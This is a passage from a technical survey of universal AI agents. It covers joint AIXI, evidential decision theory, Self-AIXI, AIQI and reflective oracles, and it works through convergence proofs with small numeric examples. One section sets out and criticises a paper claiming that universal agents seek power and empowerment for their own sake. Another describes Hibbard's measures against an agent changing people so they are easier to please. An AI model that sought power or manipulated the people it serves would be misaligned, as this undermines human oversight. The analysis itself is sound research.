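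He also proves an equivalence that holds for any environment and any computable rule for corrupting the agent's actions. The corrupted variant produces each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment that includes the corruption, so the two get the same expected reward. This is reassuring, but it only turns a fault in the agent into a feature of its environment, where AIXI has no more than its usual guarantees. The proof also assumes that whatever corrupts the actions leaves the recalculation intact. A falling anvil would probably destroy that too, but the agent only needs to have predicted this beforehand.

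### One distribution for actions and percepts

The direct repair is to have the model predict the agent's actions too. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and that AIXI itself can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth could find no solid formal proof of the claim about AIXI, and he and Hutter examined both claims in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

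Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal distribution $M$ from the first section to the whole history, with actions and percepts in one sequence. After the history $h$ and the action $a$, it predicts the percept $e$ with probability

$$M(e \mid h,a) = \frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

It then uses these predictions in place of AIXI's and chooses its actions with the same alternating maxima and sums.

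We can write $M$ as a mixture of joint hypotheses $\nu_i$ with prior weights $w_i$, which shows what the actions do:

$$M(e \mid h,a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid h,a), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{M(ha)}$$

The term $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ that the agent is considering. Each action therefore multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that action. AIXI and Ortega's agent leave these factors out. Joint AIXI counts its actions as evidence but still picks them by maximising.

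If each hypothesis in $M$ paired a policy with an environment, and the prior weights of the two were independent, the factors for the actions would cancel and leave AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. But $M$ also contains hypotheses that AIXI's mixture lacks, programs in which a single computation produces both the actions and the percepts. One of these might simulate a laboratory containing a robot and obtain the robot's actions by simulating its processor. In such a program, an electrode or an anvil can change what the robot does.

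### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, while causal decision theory judges it by the action's effects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that make a series of choices. AIXI treats its actions causally, while joint AIXI treats them evidentially.

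Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be ill or healthy. A pill helps a little in either case. Under the hypothesis that the agent is ill, it takes the pill with probability 0.9, and under the hypothesis that it is healthy, with probability 0.1. The table gives the reward in each case.

| | With the pill | Without the pill |
|---|---|---|
| If ill | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| If healthy | 0.9 | 0.8 |

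AIXI keeps the probability of each hypothesis at one half, so taking the pill is worth 0.65 and refusing it is worth 0.5. Joint AIXI assigns illness a probability of 0.9 if it takes the pill and 0.1 if it refuses. Taking the pill is then worth $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and refusing it is worth $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. Joint AIXI therefore refuses the pill, even though the pill would help it whether or not it is ill.

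Both hypotheses are wrong about how joint AIXI decides, as in the earlier example of an agent that counted its own moves as evidence. Here, joint AIXI refuses the pill whether it is sick or healthy. If it faces the choice often, hypotheses that predict constant refusal will gain weight, and refusing will stop being good news. More accurate self-knowledge would therefore correct this particular mistake.

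That knowledge can cause a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is zero, so its expected value given that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant construct one that searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it searches long enough, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does take the five, and anything follows from the false statement that it takes the ten.

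Joint AIXI never divides by zero, since $M$ gives every finite history positive probability. But a very small probability can do almost as much harm. Suppose an agent has taken the five for a long time. Under hypothesis A, which has weight 0.999, the agent takes the ten with probability one in a million, and both notes are genuine. Under hypothesis B, which has weight 0.001, the agent takes the ten with probability one in a hundred, and the ten is a worthless forgery.

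If the agent now considers taking the ten, that choice is strong evidence for B, because B gives it ten thousand times the probability that A does. The probability of B rises to 0.91, and the expected value of the ten falls to about 91 cents. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore takes the five. Each time it does, the weight of B relative to A falls by only 1 per cent, so the agent takes the five about 230 times before it tries the ten. AIXI with the same two beliefs about the notes would value the ten at \$9.99 and take it immediately.

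An evidential agent facing a series of choices also has to decide how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. Suppose a good judge of character put money in a box if she expected the agent to leave a coin on the table tomorrow. Today the agent opens the box. An agent that conditions on its whole plan would treat its intention to leave the coin as evidence that the box is full. Joint AIXI conditions only on its current action, opening the box. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory and find it "somewhat short-sighted". Hutter's older alternative to AIXI can be read as an attempt to account for intended actions in advance, but Wyeth and Hutter report, in an unpublished result, that it doesn't satisfy the conditions for a chronological semimeasure.

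### What the joint model can fail to learn

In one of the simplest environments that respond to actions, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. AIXI learns this rule quickly, whichever actions it chooses. If the rule takes 10 bits to describe, AIXI's mixture gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least $2^{-10}$, however long the sequence of actions is.

The joint model has no such guarantee. In the joint history, every second digit copies the one before it. As the first section mentioned, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that $M$ can fail on sequences of this kind when the other digits follow no computable rule. Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to agents, showing that for some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability that the joint model gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. For instance, if the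 model gives the right digit a probability of only 0.9 on infinitely many occasions, the total is below 1 per cent after 44 of them.

The joint model therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture, meaning that its probabilities can fall below any fixed positive fraction of AIXI's. Universal predictors get their loss bounds from domination, so AIXI's bounds don't carry over to joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint model either, because learning from actions should sometimes improve a prediction.

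They also mention another mixture, which keeps all the joint hypotheses but lets only the percepts change their weights, following the first of Ortega's two rules. Up to a constant factor, this mixture dominates both AIXI's and the joint model's. They describe it as containing both causal and evidential hypotheses, judged by causal standards. An agent that maximised reward under this mixture would keep AIXI's loss bounds for its predictions, though they don't analyse such an agent further.

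Normalising $M$'s predictions so that they add up to 1 also helps, because the joint model then learns every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers. As long as the percepts keep coming, the probability it assigns to the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. The proof uses the fact that a program can compute each percept in such an environment from the history.

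The positive and negative results together show that the original model goes wrong in the copying environment by leaving some probability unassigned. On the bad sequences, the rescaled probability of the right digit converges to 1, so the wrong digit's probability must become negligible compared with the right one's. Nearly all the probability that the original model fails to give to the right digit must therefore be missing. At a bad moment, the right digit might have probability 0.85 and the wrong one 0.01, with 0.14 missing. Rescaling then raises the right digit's probability to about 0.99. The joint model gives little weight to the wrong reward, but it keeps giving weight to programs that will never print another symbol. An agent using the usual value formula treats this as a serious risk of death, even though it can't die in this environment.

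Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result for normalisation is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question. The result also gives no rate of convergence, whereas AIXI's predictions converge fast for the actions it takes, even in such environments.

### Why AIXI's own actions are hard to learn

Counting losses in bits, as in the first section, shows how actions can spoil predictions about percepts. In one joint hypothesis, the actions are tosses of a fair coin and the rewards copy them. Suppose its weight is $2^{-20}$. Over 1,000 steps it loses 1,000 bits on the actions and none on the rewards, so $M$'s total loss is at most 1,020 bits.

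This bound covers actions and rewards together. If $M$ also loses 1,000 bits on the actions, it can lose at most 20 on the rewards. But if it finds a partial pattern in the actions and loses only 900 bits on them, the bound allows a loss of up to 120 bits on the rewards. Hypotheses that predict the actions well can keep their weight even if they predict the rewards poorly. This can't happen in AIXI's mixture, where predicting actions well doesn't increase a hypothesis's weight.

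The problem would disappear if some hypothesis in $M$ correctly described both the agent's actions and its environment. $M$ would then predict the whole history almost as well as that hypothesis, and on average it could not gain enough on the actions to offset an unlimited loss on the percepts. This condition is the grain of truth from the second section, which Demski and Garrabrant call realizability. They warn that without it, a Bayesian learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its probabilities may not match the frequencies of what happens.

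Joint AIXI doesn't satisfy the condition. Every hypothesis in $M$ is a distribution that some program can approximate from below. To choose an action, joint AIXI has to compare expected rewards under the whole mixture, and finding the largest of them is harder than anything its hypotheses can do. Its actions therefore come from a source outside the class. The same is true of AIXI, but AIXI avoids the consequences by never trying to predict its actions. (With a reflective oracle, an agent of this kind can be among its own hypotheses.)

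Wyeth and Hutter can't assume that any hypothesis predicts the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI doesn't choose its actions to make its own predictions fail, and it may never produce one of the bad sequences. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. A program can print that history, so if joint AIXI settles on this policy, its predictions will converge to the right ones. In environments where good behaviour takes more calculation, its actions might be irregular enough to prevent this convergence, but whether they ever are is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments.

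Even if joint AIXI learned perfectly, it would answer only half of the objection. It can predict that an accident will change its behaviour, but it doesn't use that prediction when planning. Suppose that pressing a button today gives a reward of 0.1 but leaves the agent stuck with the left door tomorrow. The left door gives nothing and the right door gives 1. The model predicts that after pressing the button, the agent will go left with probability 0.99. But the value formula takes the maximum over tomorrow's actions, as if the agent were free to go right, so pressing the button gets a value of 1.1, compared with 1 for not pressing it.

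If the agent averaged over its predicted actions instead of maximising, pressing the button would be worth only $0.1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.11$. If it also expected to go right with probability 0.99 when it didn't press, not pressing would be worth 0.99, so it would leave the button alone.

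## Agents that learn their own value function by predicting themselves

Joint AIXI predicts that pressing the button will leave it stuck with the left door, but it plans as if it could still go right. An agent can avoid this mistake if it judges each action by what it expects to do afterwards. This requires an estimate of its own future performance, which it can learn from its record the same way it learns about the world.

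### Past values as data

Ordinary planning works out the value of a history by looking forward, to the values of the histories that may follow it. Hibbard's self-modelling agent, which the second section introduced as an agent whose model contains a value function by design, looks back instead. After step $t$, it calculates a past value for every step $i$ so far:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

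Here $h_j$ is the history up to step $j$, $u(h_j)$ is its utility, and the denominator scales up short totals so that they are comparable with totals over infinitely many steps. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the first three utilities are 0, 0 and 1. The past values are then 0.29, 0.67 and 2, the highest possible value. If the fourth utility is 0, the third past value falls to 1.33. The newest past values are unreliable because they cover few steps, but the agent recalculates every past value as more utilities arrive.

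Adding these past values to the observations gives the extended history $h'_t$, and $q$ is the most probable program that explains it. The predicted value of an action is then

$$v(h_t a) = \sum_r r\;P_q\big(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a\big)$$

The agent looks no further ahead than this one action. So nothing in the calculation assumes that the agent will keep its present form.

Hibbard designed the agent this way so that it could judge improvements to itself. A real agent can only approximate the forward recursion, and a faster computer would give it a better approximation. But it can't use its present computer to work out what it would calculate on a faster one, because the simulation would run too slowly to keep up with the environment. Hibbard (2015) adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the recursion can't express damage to the agent either. An agent that learns from past values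 can instead discover that more computing power tends to bring higher totals. Similarly, chess programs' ratings rise with search depth regularly enough that people can predict an improved program's rating before building it. The agent also prefers short programs, so its model should explain its own improvements and those of other agents in the same way, which lets it learn from their experience.

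Hibbard argues that an agent's short experience and modest computing power only ever allow it a rough model of itself, so it doesn't need a model of that model, and so on without end. That seems right, but he doesn't prove that the predicted values become accurate or that the agent's choices approach the best ones.

The designer also decides what counts as a past value. Hibbard uses this freedom to discourage the agent from changing people so that they are easier to please. Here, utility comes from how simulated people would judge events. Suppose people as they were before an action would rate the later events 0.4, but people as they are afterwards would rate the same events 0.9. The agent then records a past value of 0 for that action. The strictest of Hibbard's three tests allows no such increase at any later time, while the others look at the average or the trend. A model that generalises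 well will predict 0 for similar actions in future. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent's model will do this, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

### When the environment predicts the agent

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A deterministic player loses every game to an opponent with enough computing power to predict it. Hibbard simulated such contests with players that used lookup tables to predict each other. The length of a player's table represented its computing power, and the table grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the computing power and the other could never recover. More frequent random moves made the contest stable.

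A player with an accurate model of a stronger opponent predicts that both heads and tails will lose. Hibbard therefore gives his agent the extra option of letting chance pick one of the ordinary actions. The agent's record marks moves chosen this way, but its model of the environment leaves the marks out because the environment has no access to them. When the agent evaluates its options, however, it treats "let chance decide" as a single action, whichever ordinary action chance picks. In matching pennies, its record would show an average reward of about 0 for choosing heads, 0 for choosing tails and 0.5 for letting chance decide, so it would let chance decide.

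Letting chance pick every action equally often is ideal for matching pennies but not for every game. Suppose matching on heads pays 3, matching on tails pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. The opponent knows the player's odds but not the outcome of each toss. Showing heads a quarter of the time then guarantees an average of 0.75, while equal odds guarantee only 0.5.

### Self-AIXI step by step

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, applied self-prediction to AIXI. Their agent, Self-AIXI, uses two mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers environments, as in AIXI, and percepts change its weights $w(\nu \mid h)$. The mixture $\zeta$ covers policies that the agent might be following, and the agent's own actions change its weights:

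$$\omega(\pi \mid hae) = \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

Self-AIXI therefore learns about itself by observing its own actions. Because the two sets of weights are separate, its actions give it no evidence about the environment. Self-AIXI therefore can't make Joint AIXI's mistake of refusing a helpful pill because taking it would have been evidence of illness.

To evaluate an action, the agent averages over both mixtures:

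$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) = \sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi \mid h)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the total reward Self-AIXI expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as it predicts it will. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$.

Suppose a cook can order soup each morning for a reward of 0.4, or buy ingredients for no immediate reward. If the cook buys ingredients, following the recipe that evening gives a reward of 1 and improvising gives 0. A cook who thinks both are equally likely values buying ingredients at 0.5, ignoring discounting, and so buys them. In the evening, the cook compares the two rewards and follows the recipe. This is evidence about the cook's own policy, so the next morning the cook might expect to follow the recipe with probability 2/3, and the day after with probability 3/4. The value of buying ingredients rises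 accordingly, even though the cook's beliefs about food haven't changed.

AIXI would have given the ingredients a value of 1 from the start, because it plans the evening as well as the morning. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and ten steps to go, its formula contains 349,525 maximisations, one for every history after which it might act. Self-AIXI maximises only over its next action and predicts its later actions instead of maximising over them. It still has to average over possible futures, but Catt and colleagues point out that the value of an agent's current policy is typically easier to estimate than the value of the best policy.

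Each maximisation may improve slightly on what $\zeta$ predicted. The improved action enters the history and $\zeta$ learns from it, so later estimates take the improvement into account. Catt and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, which train a network to predict the good moves their search finds. In experiments with simplified, computable versions of both agents, the version of Self-AIXI did better than that of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Self-AIXI has the same rewards, discount factor and instruction to maximise as AIXI.

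### The convergence theorem

The main theorem states that, for every environment $\mu$ in the class that $\xi$ covers,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\right] \to 0$$

as the history grows. Here $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy and $V^{*}_{\xi}$ is the best value achievable under the mixture, which is AIXI's value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the proof needs three assumptions:

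- The class of environments contains the true one, with positive weight.
- The class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, with positive weight.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen after actions it doesn't take.

The proof starts from the assumption that $\pi_S$ is in the policy class. Under this assumption, $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions for the same reason that $\xi$ learns to predict the percepts. The value of following $\zeta$ then approaches the value of following $\pi_S$, so the best next action is eventually worth only a small amount $\beta$ more than the action $\zeta$ predicts.

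A small $\beta$ shows that the agent can gain little by changing one action, but it might still gain a lot by changing several. The off-policy condition is meant to exclude this. Consider the shortfall, the difference between the best achievable value and the value of following $\zeta$. After the action that leads to the largest shortfall, the shortfall must on average be at most $1+\alpha$ times as large as after the action the agent takes, with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. The average shortfall is then at most

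$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 0.18, and it goes to zero as $\beta$ does. (Catt and colleagues define the condition in terms of the agent's own value, but their proof applies it to the value of $\zeta$.)

The theorem concerns value under the agent's own mixture, so it doesn't yet show that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI in the true environment. To show that, Catt and colleagues also assume that, given Self-AIXI's experience, $\xi$ eventually predicts correctly what would happen if AIXI took over. They also prove that Self-AIXI approaches the best achievable value in certain classes where some other policies can do so, provided the value of $\zeta$ keeps up with the values of those policies. They had not found an interesting class where this condition holds.

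### Two criticisms of its assumptions

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the proof requires a policy class containing Self-AIXI, but the paper gives no example of one. Catt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave finding an example to future work. Adding a mixture to its own class doesn't change its predictions, because mixing it with itself has no effect. But Self-AIXI's policy $\pi_S$ differs from the mixture $\zeta$, since it maximises where $\zeta$ only predicts. Adding $\pi_S$ to the class changes $\zeta$, which may change the values and therefore $\pi_S$. Reflective oracles can solve this problem.

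The off-policy condition is harder to defend. Wyeth writes that it "essentially assumes the conclusion" and illustrates this with an example suggested by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent on an island is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. But if it jumps into the water, it could choose to sink and drown, and it isn't sure that it will choose to swim.

Suppose staying on the island gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. Jumping gives no reward at that step, but swimming then gives 1 at every step, while sinking gives 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan, jumping and then swimming, is worth 0.9. Let the agent's policy class contain two policies that both stay on the island. If in the water, the first would swim and the second would sink, and their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Jumping is then worth $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, less than 0.3, so the agent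 stays. Both policies predicted this, so their weights don't change, and the agent stays the next day as well.

If someone pushed the agent in, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. Its true policy is therefore the first of the two, which is in the class. The agent also knows its environment perfectly and predicts every action it takes, but it gets 0.3 forever instead of 0.9. Only the off-policy condition fails. The shortfall is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ after staying and $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ after jumping. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.25, above the limit of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$.

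Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. But here the environment is simple and known, and the problem is the agent's beliefs about itself. Wyeth seems right to object that the condition amounts to the agent knowing it would swim after jumping in, even though it has never jumped.

Wyeth tried to prove a more transparent result for a related agent that keeps a single joint distribution over its actions and percepts. He claimed that the agent is nearly optimal if it is almost certain that it will go on choosing as it does now. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may still underestimate the value of actions it never takes. For example, an agent can be almost certain that it will stay on the island without a firm belief about what it would do in the water.

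Self-distrust can also be useful. In one of Wyeth's examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own later actions can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out. An agent that always trusted itself to carry out its plans would jump into the water but would also enter the radioactive rooms.

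### Exploring instead of assuming

Kim and Lee remove the off-policy condition by making Self-AIXI explore, picking a random action with a small probability $\tau$. They still assume that the environment class contains the true environment and that the policy class contains the agent's policy, including its exploration. Then, with probability 1, the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays within some $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. This result is stronger than the original theorem, which concerned only averages and values under the agent's mixture.

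The proof follows an imaginary future in which the agent acts better than it expects to. At each step, the shortfall is at most the gain available from changing one action, plus $\gamma$ times the expected shortfall one step later. After $L$ steps, the remaining shortfall counts for at most $\gamma^L$, which is small if $L$ is large. The agent must therefore judge single actions well along imaginary futures of length $L$. Exploration makes this possible because the agent takes every action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so it has some chance of following any such future. If its predictions are accurate enough overall, they can't be badly wrong along these futures.

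The required accuracy is very high. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, the agent might follow a particular sequence of ten actions with a probability of only $0.005^{10}$, or about $10^{-23}$. The argument guarantees nothing about that sequence until the errors in the agent's overall predictions are smaller than this, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

The swimmer would jump at random with probability 0.005 per step, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of jumping within 1,000 steps. Once in the water, it would almost certainly swim. But if the island also had a deadly cliff, the swimmer would eventually jump off that too. The theorem permits this because it compares the agent only with the best possible performance from the agent's current position. Catt and colleagues deliberately aimed for this weaker kind of optimality, noting that agents that meet the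 stronger standards are certain to die.

### Predicting rewards without modelling the world

Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), applies universal induction directly to its own returns instead of modeling the environment. A return is the discounted reward that followed a past action. This resembles Hibbard's past values, but AIQI uses only completed returns and mixes many predictors instead of choosing one program.

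AIQI counts rewards over $H$ steps and rounds each return down to one of $M$ levels. The most recent returns are still unknown, because they include rewards that haven't arrived yet. AIQI therefore inserts a return into the history only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$, and keeps $N$ mixtures so that one is always ready to predict. To act, it multiplies each possible return $z$ by its predicted probability and adds up the results:

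$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_z z\;\psi(z \mid h,a)$$

Here $\psi$ is the prediction of the current mixture. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, too, eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value in the true environment, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their conditions allow AIQI to explore once in 1,000 steps, round returns to 1,000 levels, count rewards over 66 steps and insert a return every 104 steps. The proof also requires a grain of truth, which means that each mixture must contain the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the mixtures. Reflective oracles again provide an example where this requirement is met.

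An agent can therefore act almost optimally in the long run without an explicit model of its future observations. But it isn't clear how much modeling this avoids, because the shortest program that predicts the returns well may have to simulate the environment.

The theorem also applies to several interacting AIQI agents, if each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it. They converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. In matching pennies, neither player could then keep winning much more than half of the games, whereas one of Hibbard's table-based players eventually won every game.

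AIQI can do worse than AIXI when it learns from another agent's behaviour, because the value function it learns reflects how well that agent did. Suppose a long recipe brings a reward of 1 if the cook gets every step right and 0 otherwise, while a sandwich always brings 0.3. If AIQI learns from the records of a cook who completed the recipe in 15 per cent of attempts, it values starting the recipe at 0.15 and makes a sandwich instead. AIXI can learn from the same records which steps lead to a reward of 1, and then take them. Kim and Lee use an environment of this kind to prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's history even when AIXI succeeds.

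### The claim that universal agents seek power

In all these designs, the agent predicts its own behaviour to get more of a utility or reward that someone else has specified. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims that self-prediction also gives universal agents their own drive towards situations where they have more control.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next actions and their results, or roughly the number of bits needed to tell apart the futures the agent can choose between. A room with four doors that lead to different places gives 2 bits of empowerment, and a corridor with one exit gives none. Variational empowerment estimates this quantity using an approximate model.

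Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions:

$$\arg\max_a\left\{Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}\right\}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the original agent. They then write variational empowerment as the mutual information minus the total divergence between $\pi^{*}$ and $\zeta$. They argue that as Self-AIXI approaches AIXI, this divergence falls to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment, and that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as to secure future rewards.

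The convergence result comes from Catt and colleagues, so the argument needs the same assumptions about the policy class and off-policy behaviour. Even then, the result only shows that the values converge, and the policies may still differ. If going left and going right are equally good, $\zeta$ may predict one while $\pi^{*}$ chooses the other, and the divergence between them need not shrink.

A more basic problem is that reducing the divergence makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate but doesn't give the agent more control. An agent in the corridor that predicts itself perfectly has zero divergence but also zero empowerment. The maximum in Hayashi and Takahashi's equation is over models of the agent's actions, not over the places it could go.

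The derivation also seems faulty. For a single action, it equates the probability of the action given its result with the policy's prior probability of choosing that action. These are equal for every result only if the action and result are independent, in which case their mutual information is zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent that can enter either a region with many options or one with few, with the same short-term reward in both. An agent that values empowerment will prefer the region with more options. AIXI may prefer it too, if it expects those options to bring more reward later. But if the region with few options instead brings a reward of 0.7 at every step, while the other region and everything it leads to bring 0.6, an AIXI that knows this will choose the region with few options.

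## Agents whose model of the world includes themselves

The convergence theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume a grain of truth. Adding the agent's policy to its own class of hypotheses doesn't guarantee one, because the addition may change the policy. The class must already contain the best policies for agents that use it as their hypothesis class.

Game theorists face the same difficulty when two players try to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes' rule approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if their initial beliefs do not rule out what the others actually do. For about two decades, the only classes of strategies known to meet this condition were small. One contained only strategies that cooperate until a set round and respond to any defection by defecting forever.

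### An oracle that can toss a coin

A reflective oracle, unlike a halting oracle, answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs $\alpha$ with probability greater than $p$.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires that for each program and input there are probabilities $q_\alpha$ that add up to 1 and fit the oracle's answers. The oracle must answer yes if $p$ is below $q_\alpha$ and no if $p$ is above it. If $p$ equals $q_\alpha$, the oracle may answer at random.

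This exception prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where a random answer is allowed. Every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin.

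The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 4/7, outputs 1 with probability 2/7, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then use some fixed $q_0$ between 4/7 and 5/7, and $q_1 = 1 - q_0$, so the predicted probabilities sum to 1. An agent can find $q_0$ to any precision by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of length 1/1,024.

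No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one is limit computable. Such an oracle is weaker than a halting oracle, because the randomness in its answers removes the information needed to decide whether a program halts.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. These include every computable environment whose probabilities add up to 1, as well as environments that contain other reflective AIXI agents.

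The agent itself must also be a program with access to the oracle, and the difficult part is choosing between actions that may have equal values. Ordinary computation can approximate two values forever without establishing that they are equal. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by building a program that outputs "left" with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right})\right)$$

and asking the oracle whether this is above one half. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may say either, and either action is optimal.

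These random answers also let the agents play games that require randomness. In matching pennies, a player who expects heads with probability 0.51 should always choose the same action, which a good predictor can exploit. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same value. This seems an unlikely coincidence, but the oracle can bring it about because it has some freedom in assigning the probability left over by programs that don't finish. If the programs that finish give heads probability 0.48 and tails 0.49, the oracle can divide the remaining 0.03 so that each gets 0.5.

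Wyeth and colleagues use a suitable mixture over such strategies to recover Kalai and Lehrer's result for a class that includes every computable strategy, provided the game is repeated and its rules are known. If the agents don't know the game, a belief that exploring is dangerous can keep them from learning, as AIXI's dogmatic prior did. The theorem for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling. Each agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each agent is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of its best response then approaches 1.

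The same construction gives Self-AIXI a policy class that contains its own policy, which fills one of the two gaps in its convergence theorem. The other gap is the condition on actions that the agent doesn't take. Wyeth and colleagues report that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

Reflective AIXI can thus predict other agents as capable as itself, but it still takes its own actions as inputs. It can model the effect of an electrode in another agent's processor and still plan as though its own later choices were safe from such interference.

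### One model and one action at a time

Wyeth removes this last separation in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It applies universal induction with a reflective oracle to the joint history of actions and percepts, and calls the resulting mixture $\xi$. It then takes the action

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots \mid h, a\right]$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of the reward at step $t$. The maximum covers only the present action, and $\xi$ predicts the later ones. Joint AIXI, which had no oracle, could not be among its own hypotheses. This agent can, so its predictions converge for the histories its own choices produce.

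Wyeth also compares $\xi$ with a pair of separate mixtures, $\zeta$ for policies and $\psi$ for environments. One program with access to the oracle can take its actions from $\zeta$ and its percepts from $\psi$. That program is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, so $\xi$ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the pair gives it. In the other direction, the action predictions of $\xi$ are one of the policies in $\zeta$, and its percept predictions are one of the environments in $\psi$. If their prior weights are $\omega(\xi)$ and $w(\xi)$, then

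$$\psi(h)\,\zeta(h) \;\ge\; w(\xi)\,\omega(\xi)\,\xi(h)$$

The joint model and the pair therefore agree up to constant factors. If these factors are $2^{-20}$ in one direction and $2^{-30}$ in the other, the total losses of the two models differ by at most 30 bits, however long the history is.

A universal predictor doesn't need a predefined boundary between agent and environment. An agent that models its actions and its environment separately can approximately learn that they are connected, and one that models them jointly can learn that they aren't. Wyeth regards the difference as one of initial bias.

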